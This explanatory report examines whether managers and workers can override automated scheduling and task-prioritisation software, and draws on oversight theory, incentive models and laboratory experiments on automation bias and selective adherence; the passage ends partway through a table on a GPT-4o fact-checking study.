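# Can people override automated scheduling and task prioritisation at work?

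## What automated scheduling does at work, and what it takes to override it

Automated scheduling software forecasts demand, converts the forecast into staffing needs and assigns people to shifts or stations. Automated prioritisation software decides or recommends which task, case or patient a worker handles next, often by using a score. Both are forms of algorithmic management, in which software wholly or partly takes over managers' work of instructing, scheduling, monitoring and evaluating workers. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a brief on a survey of over 6,000 managers in six countries, lists fifteen such uses, starting with work schedules and work activities. Of the American managers surveyed, 90% reported at least one of these uses at their firm. Some of this software uses simple arithmetic rather than AI.

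Employers often say that a person can overrule the software, and the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Here, overriding a system means replacing its output with one's own decision before or while that output takes effect. Whether people at work can do this and whether it improves the result are separate questions, but both depend on what the software produces and where a person could step in.

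### From forecast to shift

Scheduling runs in four steps: a demand forecast, a staffing requirement, an assignment of people to shifts, and adjustments on the day.

The forecast starts from past counts of whatever drives the work. *The Labor Forecast*, a manual from the workforce software maker Kronos, gives the example of a Monday between 9 and 10 am, for which the program uses the customer counts from the previous three Mondays (1,630, 1,410 and 1,474). Newer products fit a machine-learning model to the records. *Concept*, Workday's guide for administrators, describes one that uses data such as sales, foot traffic and transaction volume. A person can then multiply the forecast by a chosen factor to adjust for a season or a particular event.

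Next the program works out how many staff the expected customers require. It multiplies the expected volume by a labour standard, the time that one small unit of work takes (Kronos gives 4 seconds for scanning an item at the till), and spreads the resulting hours over the day in 15-minute slots. Suppose a shop expects 240 customers between 2 and 6 pm and one cashier serves 10 an hour. That makes 60 customers an hour, so the software schedules 6 cashiers. The result is seldom a whole number, so the company decides when a figure such as 3.7 is rounded up to 4 or down to 3. It also sets minimum and maximum staffing levels, since a shop with 13 registers has no use for 20 cashiers. These settings involve a good deal of judgement, but few people look at them. In one of the manual's examples, a need for 9.25 clerks for an hour is rounded down to 9, which leaves 15 minutes of work out of the plan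 unless someone has switched on a feature that pools the fractions.

Then the program fills the slots with named employees. It must obey hard limits, such as the hours a person may work in a day, and it meets preferences, such as the shifts people would like, where it can. Demand in shops swings so much that the shifts overlap irregularly. INFORMS (2004), the American society for operations research, gave the example of a shop open from 9 am to 9 pm whose staff might work 9 to 5, 10 to 6 or 1 to 9. A shop wastes wages if it has too many people on the floor and loses sales if it has too few.

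On the day, the forecast is wrong to some degree, and someone has to call people in, send them home or move a break. Software can make some of these changes by rerunning with updated figures. Scheduling then overlaps with prioritisation, because moving someone mid-shift decides what they do next.

### From data to the next task

A prioritisation system collects data on each case, computes a score, sorts the cases by score and offers or hands over the one at the top. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, describe such a system in unusual detail. It orders the queue of security incidents in Microsoft Defender for tens of thousands of organisations. The system treats each incident as a bundle of components, such as a severity label, an attack technique or the involvement of a critical machine, and adds up their contributions:

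score of an incident = sum over its components of (rarity × frequency)

A component's rarity is roughly the logarithm of the number of past incidents divided by the number that contained it. A component found in one incident in a thousand therefore counts about ten times as much as one found in half of all incidents. Each repetition of an alert adds less to the score, so a noisy detector cannot push an incident to the top by raising the same alert fifty times. Microsoft's researchers can manually scale a component's rarity to between a tenth and double its original value, because a rare signal is not always urgent. Scores refresh with a median delay of 5 seconds, and the analyst sees which components contributed most.

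An analyst can open incidents out of order but cannot change the weights. Freitas and colleagues built and tested a feature that would let an organisation's feedback change a component's weight, but Microsoft has not switched it on. Six votes in the same direction would double or halve the weight.

Other systems also choose who does each task. *Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being* (Duckworth, Zlatev and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for financial firms that check trading data for errors. The model estimates how long a task will take an analyst by multiplying the average time for that type of task by the task's complexity, then dividing by the analyst's efficiency at that type. A 20-minute task of complexity 1.5 would take an analyst of efficiency 1.2 about 25 minutes. A search algorithm then tries many allocations and favours those likely to finish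 the high-priority work in the hours available, while also taking into account how rewarding each analyst finds the tasks. Managers may alter the proposed allocation, and the firm can re-run the model as circumstances change during the day.

In customer service, software assigns work more directly. Salesforce's *Omni-Channel for Administrators* (2023) describes software that takes waiting cases oldest first, or urgent ones first if the company has set that up, and sends each to a qualified worker with capacity left.

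### How binding the output is

A recommendation has no effect until somebody acts on it. In *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) audited a tool that recommends the order in which an academic hiring committee should read CVs and leaves every decision to the committee. Walmart (2025) announced a tool that recommends tasks to its overnight stocking teams.

A default takes effect unless somebody changes it. The cashiers' rota is a default in most shops, so if the manager does nothing, the six cashiers turn up.

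An enforced decision leaves the person no such choice. Enforcement means technical limits that make the output binding or restrict how far anyone can change it, and it is often set with a checkbox. An older edition of Salesforce's *PresenceUserConfig*, a page of settings for the same routing software, describes options that let the employer either allow workers to decline a case or have the system accept it for them. NiCE's *Set Up Omni-Channel*, a guide to connecting another vendor's call-centre software, describes the same setting, which makes the worker's "decline" icon unavailable when declining is turned off. In Kronos, head office can set a shop's opening hours and prevent the shop from editing them.

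When a system enforces a schedule or task order, people sometimes use a workaround, which means getting a different result without using the official override. For example, a manager who cannot reduce the number of cashiers but can edit the opening hours might enter a false closing time of 4 pm.

The three levels are less distinct in practice. A Salesforce customer can let workers decline tasks but also have the software change a worker's availability status whenever she declines. A recommended order can in effect become a decision when there is more work than people can finish. Using 300 synthetic CVs, Mohammadi and colleagues found that a committee reading in the tool's order would reach 95% of the relevant candidates after about half the pile. A committee that stopped there would leave about seven of the 150 relevant candidates unread, in effect rejecting them because of where the tool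 had placed them. Large security teams already have more work than they can finish. Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which such organisations faced up to 232 incidents a day and never resolved 51% of them.

### Who is objecting

How much force an automated system's output has also depends on a person's role. The manager who runs the system can treat the rota as a default and edit it. The rota is closer to an order for a cashier, who can contest his shifts but can't edit them himself. Contesting a decision means asking, as the person affected, for it to be explained, reviewed and changed.

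Contesting a shift helps a worker only if a reviewer hears the complaint and has the power to change the result. The reviewer might be a personnel officer or, in the end, a judge. Reviews tend to happen after the shift is over, when the only remedies left are back pay or a new rule. The reviewer also didn't see the shop during the shift and has to rely on whatever records the company kept.

Letting managers override a schedule does not give workers a way to contest it, and the two powers can conflict. If a manager decides that six cashiers are too many and sends three home, each of those three loses four hours' pay and would want to contest her override. An employer can truthfully claim that humans control the schedule even when the workers have no say in it.

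### The closed street

Now suppose the manager learns that the council will close the street on Thursday afternoon. This is private information, a fact that the person on the spot knows and the system does not. The forecast is still 240 customers and the rota still has 6 cashiers. If half the customers stay away, 30 an hour will come, 3 cashiers could serve them, and the unchanged rota would include 12 paid hours with no work. But if the council is closing the street for a market, more people than usual may walk past the door. The closure gives her a reason to look at the schedule again, but she can't yet tell from it how many cashiers she will need.

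To change the schedule well, the manager first needs the authority to do it, and the change has to persist. In Workday's product, a user with the right permissions could multiply the forecast by 0.5, which would lower the staffing requirement. If she removes three names from the rota instead, the forecast stays at 240 customers, and a later run may well call for the three cashiers again. If a regional office has to approve the change and doesn't answer until Friday, she doesn't have the authority to make it on Thursday.

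Besides her own knowledge, she needs to know what went into the 240. Someone at head office may already have entered the closure. If so, the 240 is already far below the figure for an ordinary Thursday, and halving it would count the closure twice. She cannot find this out from a screen that shows only "6 cashiers".

She needs time to notice the problem, check the forecast and reach the cashiers before they set off for work. Software can increase or reduce that time. At Walmart, team leads and store managers estimated from early results that the task tool had cut shift planning from 90 minutes to 30. Team leads are better placed to override the tool if they spend some of the saved hour checking its list. If their employer fills that hour with other duties, they have only 30 minutes to both plan and check.

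The change also takes skill. Six cashiers can serve exactly the 60 customers an hour in the forecast, so the original plan has no slack. Three cashiers for 30 customers would have none either. Customers arrive unevenly, and if 20 of the 30 come within 15 minutes, three cashiers will serve seven or eight in that time and the rest will queue. A manager who has built rotas by hand might keep four cashiers and have one stock shelves until the queue grows.

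Even with all that, she may leave the schedule alone if changing it counts against her or makes extra work. A company might grade managers on how closely they keep to the generated rota, or demand a written justification for every edit and none for leaving a bad schedule in place. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that people who have to file a report after overruling a system may let an output stand if they believe they would have no good explanation. So the fifth condition is that there is no penalty for the override itself, meaning one that applies whether or not she was right. Her employer can still fairly ask whether four cashiers was a sensible number given what she knew on Wednesday.

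### The same conditions from the theory of oversight

Sterz and colleagues, a group of psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists, considered the oversight of AI systems in general. They argue that a person overseeing a system reduces its risks if and only if she meets four conditions. Causal power means she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access means she knows enough about the situation she is deciding on. Self-control means she can choose a course of action and follow it through. Fitting intentions means she wants what her role requires of her. On their account, the first three together amount to moral responsibility, and adding the fourth makes her oversight effective.

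| Condition | What to ask of a workplace | Nearest condition in Sterz and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | Can she make the change, and does it hold? | Causal power |
| Information | Can she see what the output rests on? | Epistemic access |
| Time | Can she check and act before it takes effect? | Epistemic access, at the extreme causal power |
| Skill | Could she work out a better answer herself? | None of its own; it supports several |
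| No penalty | Does the act of overriding cost her anything? | Fitting intentions, in part |

The lists differ partly because the authors deliberately left out competence. They argue that being competent just means knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the other conditions already cover. That is fair as a definition, but it helps to treat skill separately when studying workplaces, because a company can give a manager every figure and permission and still have nobody left who can draw up a rota.

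The treatment of penalties matters more. Sterz and colleagues separate real options from "pseudo-options", which only seem to influence the system: a stop button that does not work, or a workplace that by default ignores what the overseer does. An edit that the next run wipes out is a pseudo-option. But they count an unattractive option as real, such as pressing a stop button that halts a whole production line. By that reasoning, a manager who would lose her bonus for changing the rota still has causal power, and if she leaves it alone, the failure is attributed to her intentions. Listing the penalty as a separate condition makes it the responsibility of the employer, who can remove it.

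Override options that have no real effect may affect people as well as outcomes. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than participants with a meaningful choice. This is evidence only about how overseers feel in a single task, but it fits the worry that people whose edits never take effect will stop looking for reasons to make them.

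None of the five covers self-control. The examples given are an overseer who has not slept and one whose mind wanders because watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull. A shop manager at the end of a double shift may be just as tired or distracted. Nor do the five guarantee good intentions, since a manager could have all of them and still use the override to give her friends the best shifts. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) discusses the four conditions and concedes that designers may not be able to keep out overseers with bad intentions, though they can make the job satisfying enough that more overseers want to do it properly. The five are best read as a minimum, which an outsider can check from permissions, screens, rotas and staff rules without judging anyone's motives.

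### Errors in both directions

Even when all five conditions hold, people can follow software too often or too rarely. Automation bias is accepting a system's output, or missing what it fails to flag, when other available information shows that it is wrong. For example, a nurse might take the next patient on the triage list even though a man further down has turned grey in front of her. Sterz and colleagues note that this bias is especially likely with systems that work well, because it is then rational to pay attention to other things. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a system's output even when following it would give better results. For example, a warehouse supervisor might go back to his own picking routes after one bad suggestion, even though the software's routes have been faster all month.

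Deskilling happens more slowly. People lose the ability to do a task unaided, or never acquire it, because a system does it for them. For example, a planner who has approved generated rotas for five years might be unable to write one when the system goes down.

A count of overrides does not distinguish automation bias from algorithm aversion. The override rate is the share of all the system's outputs that people change, while the catch rate is the share of its wrong outputs that they change. Suppose 20 out of 100 rotas are wrong. One manager changes 10 wrong rotas, and another changes 2 wrong rotas and 8 that were fine. Both have an override rate of 10%, but the first has a catch rate of 50% and the second has a catch rate of 10%. The override rate is usually easy to get from company records, but to calculate the catch rate, somebody has to establish which rotas were wrong, including those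 that nobody changed.

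## Theory: why a right to override may go unused

The manager who catches only 2 of 20 wrong rotas may have full authority to change them and want to do her job well. Several theories explain how she can still miss the rest, and in most of them the problem gets worse as the software improves.

### Watching is poor practice for taking over

Bainbridge (1983) made the classic version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation*, writing about process plants and flight decks. She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which mostly means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

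Taking over from an automated system requires skills that watching it does not exercise. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only watched for a long time may have become inexperienced again. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual, and without a current picture of what the plant is doing. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture, but there is no time for that when an alarm goes off.

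Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changed. She also called judging a computer's decisions "an impossible task" if a company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, since it is then unclear what standard a person should use.

Bainbridge's argument assumes that failures are rare and that the operator gets no other practice. Both assumptions fail for some of a shop manager's work, because she adjusts the rota by hand whenever the day's forecast is wrong. Bainbridge acknowledged that operators who deal with frequent alarms gain plenty of experience. Her argument applies better to building a rota from scratch, which the software does every week and the manager may do only when the system is down.

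She also suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, practice on simulators, and automatic systems whose failures are obvious. Where a person must check the details, she wanted the computer to use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. She thought the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) contains a formula for that cost, which it credits to Singh and colleagues. Write p for the share of cases the AI gets wrong, φ for the rate at which people gain skill by working on those cases, and γ for the rate at which they lose skill on cases they leave to the AI. To keep their skill constant, people must work at least this share of all cases themselves:

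γ / (φp + γ)

Suppose φ is ten times γ. People then have to work 50% of cases themselves when the AI fails on 10% of them, and 91% when it fails on 1%, which would wipe out most of the time saved. But the formula leaves out anything people learn from cases the AI got right. If checking a correct output teaches half as much as dealing with a failure, the two shares drop to 15% and 17%, so better software requires only slightly more practice. Bainbridge's problem is therefore much worse if people don't learn from checking good rotas.

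### What careful checking costs

A manager who has kept her skills may still not find it worthwhile to use them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argued in 2025 that the rarer an AI's errors become, the more it costs to motivate someone to look for them. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of a more general model.

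The AI is wrong with probability p. The worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs her c(e) and lets her catch an error with probability q(e). Extra effort gets no cheaper as she adds more, and catches no more errors than the effort before it. The final output is right with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e))

The employer can see whether an output is right but not how hard the worker checked it, so he can pay only for right outputs. Her effort affects whether the output is right only when the AI has made an error, which happens in a fraction p of cases. Yin and colleagues prove that if he pays a fixed amount per right output, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort is at least some constant divided by p. A tenfold drop in the error rate therefore raises that minimum tenfold.

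More sophisticated payment rules don't remove the problem, though the proven minimum for them is much lower. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, that minimum grows without limit as the error rate p falls, but only with the logarithm of 1/p, so it doubles when errors fall from 10% to 1%.

A simplified illustration, which is not Bastani and Cachon's own model, gives a feel for the sums. Checking a rota costs the manager c, the rota is wrong with probability p, a check catches the error with probability q, and she earns a bonus b whenever the week goes well. Checking raises her chance of the bonus by pq, so it pays only if

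b ≥ c / (pq)

With c = $1 and q = 0.8, she needs a bonus of $12.50 when 10% of rotas are wrong and $125 when 1% are. If each override also requires $20 worth of paperwork from her, those figures rise to $32.50 and $145.

The employer pays that bonus on nearly every rota, including all those that were already fine. At an error rate of 1%, he pays an average of $124.75 per rota to prevent 8 bad rotas in a thousand. If the bonus comes on top of her wages, this is worth it to him only if a bad rota costs him more than about $15,600. The check itself takes $1 of effort, so it is worth doing whenever a bad rota costs more than $125. Between those two figures, nobody will check, even though checking is worthwhile, because the bonus is too expensive for the employer. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, firms may rationally delay adopting the AI, rely on it entirely and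 accept the occasional failure, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

One weakness of the argument is that existing incentives could serve the same purpose as the bonus. A salaried manager who could lose her job over a disastrous week already has far more than $125 at stake, if someone would trace the disaster to her. Professional pride might also motivate her, although according to the Wharton summary it is probably not enough.

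The better reply is that she does not have to check everything. Suppose all the wrong rotas fall among the 5% that cover a local event. Within that group the error rate is 20%, and the bonus she needs is only $6.25. Bastani and Cachon's work supports this reply, since they found that oversight gets cheaper when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. (Yin and colleagues would instead plant known errors and pay for catching them. Bainbridge had warned against raising a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it.)

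Effort can also fall before there is a rota to check. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a 2025 model by Lu and Tomlin in which managers who are given an AI demand forecast may put less effort into their own forecasting.

### Choosing whether to hand the work over

In Bastani and Cachon's problem the AI already does the task. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, let the worker decide that as well. Working by hand, she succeeds with probability p_w, and the AI succeeds with probability p_a. If she hands the task over, she can spend effort s on looking for errors, catches one with probability φ(s), and then redoes the task herself. Her chance of success is then

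p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

The worker weighs that chance against her own effort. Her employer weighs the two differently, because a failure usually harms him more and he bears only part of the burden of her effort.

The worker's best choice is always one of three: do all the work herself, give it all to the AI without checking it, or give it all to the AI and check it. She never gives the AI only part of the work, because the tasks are all alike and the same choice is best for each. A small change in her skill or in the AI can therefore switch all her work from one option to another.

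Huang and colleagues' illustrative settings show how this can hurt the employer. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to her employer, who also counts 30% of her costs as his own. Suppose she cannot spot the AI's errors and doing the task herself costs her 2 units. Handing it to the AI saves her those 2 units and loses her an average of 1.4 (a tenth of 14), so she hands it over. The employer loses an average of 2.6 and gets back only 0.6 (30% of the 2 she saves). If she were good enough at spotting errors that catching 42% of them was worth her effort, the success rate would rise to 76% and the employer would be slightly better off.

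Improving the AI can lower the success rate. Suppose doing the task by hand takes her only 1 unit of effort and succeeds 75% of the time. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, she does the task herself, because the lower success rate from handing it over would lose her 1.4 units. If the AI improves to 70%, handing the task over loses her only 0.7 units, so she stops doing it herself and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%, even though she judges the AI correctly and has no bias towards it.

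In this model, using the tool is optional. When head office generates every rota, the manager can't choose to work by hand and decides only how hard to check. Her effort then rises gradually from zero as she gets better at spotting errors, without the sudden flips. Huang and colleagues also find that the flips are less abrupt if relying heavily on the AI has drawbacks that grow with use, but limits on the worker's time can make her more likely to hand the work over or check less.

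They don't claim to have tested any of this. They used 38 cases from one clinician to show how real data could supply the model's parameters. The clinician matched the experts' full diagnosis in 17 cases (45%) when working alone and 15 (39%) with the AI, and took about a third less time with it. This fits the model, but the difference in accuracy is only two cases.

### Never finding out who was right

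The argument so far assumes that the worker knows how good the AI is. In practice she has to learn this on the job, and de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, showed that she may never manage to. In their example, a doctor considers her own reading of each patient and a machine's, and orders a biopsy if the chance of disease seems high enough. She doesn't know whether the machine is better than she is. She updates her belief about this by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, but only after a biopsy, because otherwise she doesn't learn whether the patient was ill.

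In a made-up example, a good machine flags 90% of the patients who need a biopsy and 5% of those who don't, while a bad machine flags 80% and 10%. The doctor's accuracy is between the two, and the machine she has is in fact a good one.

While she trusts the machine, she orders biopsies only for the patients it flags. A needless biopsy lowers her trust more than a confirmed case raises it, because a bad machine would cause twice as many needless biopsies as a good one but find nearly as many real cases. If few patients are ill, even a good machine leads to enough needless biopsies that she loses trust in it. She then goes back to her own judgement and orders biopsies for some patients the machine would not have flagged. The results show that the machine was right about these patients more often than a bad machine would be, so her trust returns and the cycle starts again. With these numbers,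 the cycle never ends if fewer than about 25% of patients need a biopsy.

If the machine is bad, the doctor may never find out. When more than about 42% of patients need a biopsy, most of the machine's flags turn out to be right, and she can settle on the belief that it is better than she is. She then stops ordering biopsies for the patients it wrongly fails to flag, so she doesn't see the results that would correct her. Below about 42%, she eventually discovers her mistake.

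Someone who keeps overruling a good machine is therefore not necessarily averse to algorithms. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers teach, stressed this point when it announced the work.

The model assumes that some feedback is missing, and workplaces differ in how much. It fits security analysts well, because they learn the truth mainly about the incidents they open, and large teams leave about half of theirs unresolved. It is a poor fit for shop rotas, because the manager can count customers however many cashiers are working and compare the count with the forecast, although the count misses customers who saw the queue and left. An employer can also recover some of the missing feedback by having someone open a random sample of the cases that the software ranked last.

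The doctor also ignores evidence she already has. If one patient in ten needs a biopsy, a good machine flags 13.5% of all patients and a bad one flags 17%, so she could eventually work out which kind she has by counting the flags.

### When an override should help

In all these arguments, the person has no facts that the machine lacks. But the case for letting her override the machine rests on private information, such as the closed street. An override helps when the gain from using what she knows is larger than the error she adds by acting on it.

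Suppose a forecast of customer numbers is typically off by 30 on an ordinary day. On one day in ten, a local event shifts the number by a further 60, up or down. The manager hears about these events, but her estimate of their effect is typically off by 40, and she would be just as far off if she imagined an effect on an ordinary day. If these errors are independent, the squares of their typical sizes add up.

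| What the manager does | Average squared miss | Typical miss, in customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves every forecast alone | 900 + 0.1 × 3,600 = 1,260 | 35 |
| Adjusts on event days only | 900 + 0.1 × 1,600 = 1,060 | 33 |
| Adjusts every day | 900 + 1,600 = 2,500 | 50 |

With the same judgement, a manager can improve the forecast or make it much worse, depending on how selectively she overrides it. Even if she is selective, the average gain over all days is small because events such as closures are rare, but the gain is larger for staff working on the day of a closure.

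If her estimates were off by 80 instead of 40, replacing the forecast with her own figure would make it worse even on event days. She could still improve it by moving it part of the way toward her figure. The best fraction is 3,600 / (3,600 + 6,400), or 36%, which cuts the squared miss due to the event from 3,600 to about 2,300. This works only if the software allows partial adjustments and she knows how inaccurate her estimates are.

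She also has to avoid adjusting for a closure that head office has already entered. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a similar mistake by experienced professionals. Alex Moehring of Purdue University and his collaborators found that radiologists failed to take into account that they and the AI were often looking at the same information. He suggests that the two could sometimes perform better together if the AI were slightly weaker but trained on information the radiologist doesn't see.

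An employer could put the manager's information into the software instead of letting her change the result. This works for a street closure that the council announces in advance, and the case for overriding gets weaker as companies add such data. It works much less well for a burst pipe at seven in the morning. Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, simulated the economics of combining people with machines and found that in complex tasks the combination can bring the best return, but only if the person adds something. Otherwise it can do worse than either the person or the machine alone.

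### What data could test

A falling override rate fits almost any of these theories, but it also fits software that has improved. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs the original output, the change made to it, and an independent way of knowing which outputs were wrong.

| Theory | What the data should show | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost practice | Catch rates fall the longer people go without doing the task by hand | People who have only approved outputs for years catch as many errors as ever |
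| Cost of checking | The same people catch a smaller share of errors as errors get rarer | Catch rates do not respond to what is at stake |
| Choice to hand work over | With an optional tool, some workers abruptly stop checking, and weak checkers get worse results than before | Everyone's checking declines slowly and by similar amounts |
| Missing feedback | People keep wavering until someone shows them how the passed-over cases turned out | Seeing those results changes nothing |
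| Private information | Overrides improve results around local events and worsen them elsewhere | Overrides do equally well or badly everywhere |

Lost practice and the effort of checking are the hardest explanations to tell apart in company records, because in both cases managers catch fewer errors as the software improves. An employer could tell them apart by offering a large bonus for catching errors. Managers who had stopped checking because of the effort would start to catch errors within days, while those who had forgotten how to build a rota would check more carefully and still miss them.

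## Laboratory experiments: how often people accept wrong advice

Laboratory researchers choose the cases, so unlike most companies, they know the right answers and can deliberately make some of the advice wrong. In the standard design, one group of participants works through the cases with a computer's advice and another works through the same cases without it. The researchers assign participants to the groups at random, so any consistent difference between the groups comes from the advice.

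The unaided group matters because people also make mistakes on their own. Suppose 45% of participants convict an innocent defendant after a computer has wrongly rated him guilty. If 30% convict him without any advice, the advice accounts for 15 of the 45 percentage points.

Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses something the system did not flag. A manager who keeps six cashiers on the rota after reading about the street closure makes an error of commission. A security analyst who never opens a serious incident because the software ranked it last makes an error of omission and, unlike the manager, has no number to disagree with.

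### Flight simulators

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes the classic experiment, in which eighty students flew a simple flight simulator. Half had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The other half had only the flight instruments, and they did better. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reported that students with the computer had far lower response rates than students who had only the instruments.

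So a person can be a worse safeguard when supervising a good system than when working unaided. But students have little flying experience, so Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots who flew aircraft with computerised displays. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on it. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this only when they looked back through the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

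The pilots also tended to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that were not there. A manager may therefore give a wrong answer in good faith when her employer later asks whether she checked the forecast.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss what the system failed to flag (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong instructions (errors of commission). Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. One likely reason is that people who are warned to doubt the computer have nothing to doubt when it gives no alert.

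Alberdi et al. (2009) object to calling all such errors "over-reliance", because the word implies that the cure is to make people trust the system less. They argue that the usual responses, training and changes of procedure, don't address some of the causes. For example, a nurse who distrusts her triage list may still miss a sick man further down it because the patient at the top has all her attention.

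### Changing the answer without correcting it

People can also reject wrong advice and still reach a wrong answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) gave 150 people from Spain three criminal cases each. Each case had seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and was wrong only in the third case.

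Half the participants saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own verdict. The rest gave their own verdict first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it. Participants could choose a high, medium or low probability of guilt.

In the case where the AI's rating was wrong, 66% of the people who gave their own verdict before seeing it were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. Every group eventually saw the AI's rating, but the people who judged first serve as a control group until they saw it.

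Only 25 of the 150 participants (17%) kept the AI's wrong rating, a catch rate of 83%. But only 58 changed it to the right one. The other 67 must have chosen "medium", the only option left, which was halfway between the witnesses' accounts and the AI's rating. Even making their own judgement first gave people little protection. Of the 74 who did so, 49 were right before they saw the AI's rating and 32 were right afterwards.

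All of these changes count as successes in a catch rate. A manager who cuts six cashiers to five after hearing that the street will close has also overridden the rota, but she may still have two too many.

Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 Spanish speakers from several countries. Participants saw nine cases, three of them with a wrong AI rating, and estimated the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who had seen the wrong rating gave an average of 28, and people who had not seen it gave 18. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 71 and 80 respectively. A wrong rating shifted estimates by about ten points, even though the researchers had picked testimony that made the cases easy. Only about 30% of participants corrected all three wrong ratings.

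Correct ratings helped less reliably. In the original experiment, 63% of people who saw them first got both of the other cases right, compared with 35% of those who judged first. In the larger repeat, correct ratings made no significant difference.

### Advice that fits what people already think

People also tend to follow advice more when it agrees with them, which is called selective adherence. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which participants were more inclined to follow an algorithm when it rated a black defendant as likely to reoffend or a white defendant as unlikely to.

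In experiments on predictions of teachers' performance, participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference, and the experiments found no general automation bias.

In *‘Just like I thought’*, researchers gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of predictive policing software. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and adding explanations did not change how much they trusted the system. Whether officers like these correct a system's errors or overrule its good advice depends on whether their intuition is sound.

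### Hiring and lending professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested both possibilities in an experiment with people who hire or lend for a living. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received money, had it tripled and chose how much to send back to the lender. The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. The "generic" version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

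Next, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, 460 of them with no AI, 474 with the fair version and 477 with the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants did at the sums or how much money he sent back. The researchers told everyone with an AI which version they had, and warned users of the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

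The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. German professionals preferred German applicants and Italians preferred Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit such preferences, which could make the result less fair.

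It is less clear that the professionals were misled by bad advice. The generic AI was unfair, but it predicted performance correctly in about 91% of cases, against about 85% for the fair version. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers did not hold back a separate set of applicants for a final test. Someone who earns more by picking the better performer has a reason to follow the generic AI even after noticing that it discriminates.

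Later interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants fit this explanation, as they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this conclusion for overseers who are warned about discrimination and paid for performance. Overseers whose employer rewards them for fairness might act differently.

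### Checking less and still overruling too much

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 American adults to each judge whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that had no internet access in this experiment, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated at 80% were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

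They were right 73.5% of the time. Copying the AI would have made them right 73.3% of the time, so their work seems to have changed almost nothing. But the average hides a gain on the statements the AI was unsure about and a loss on the others. Estimates at three levels of AI confidence show the pattern:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy from copying the AI | Accuracy of people who see the AI's probability |
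| --- | --- | --- |
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

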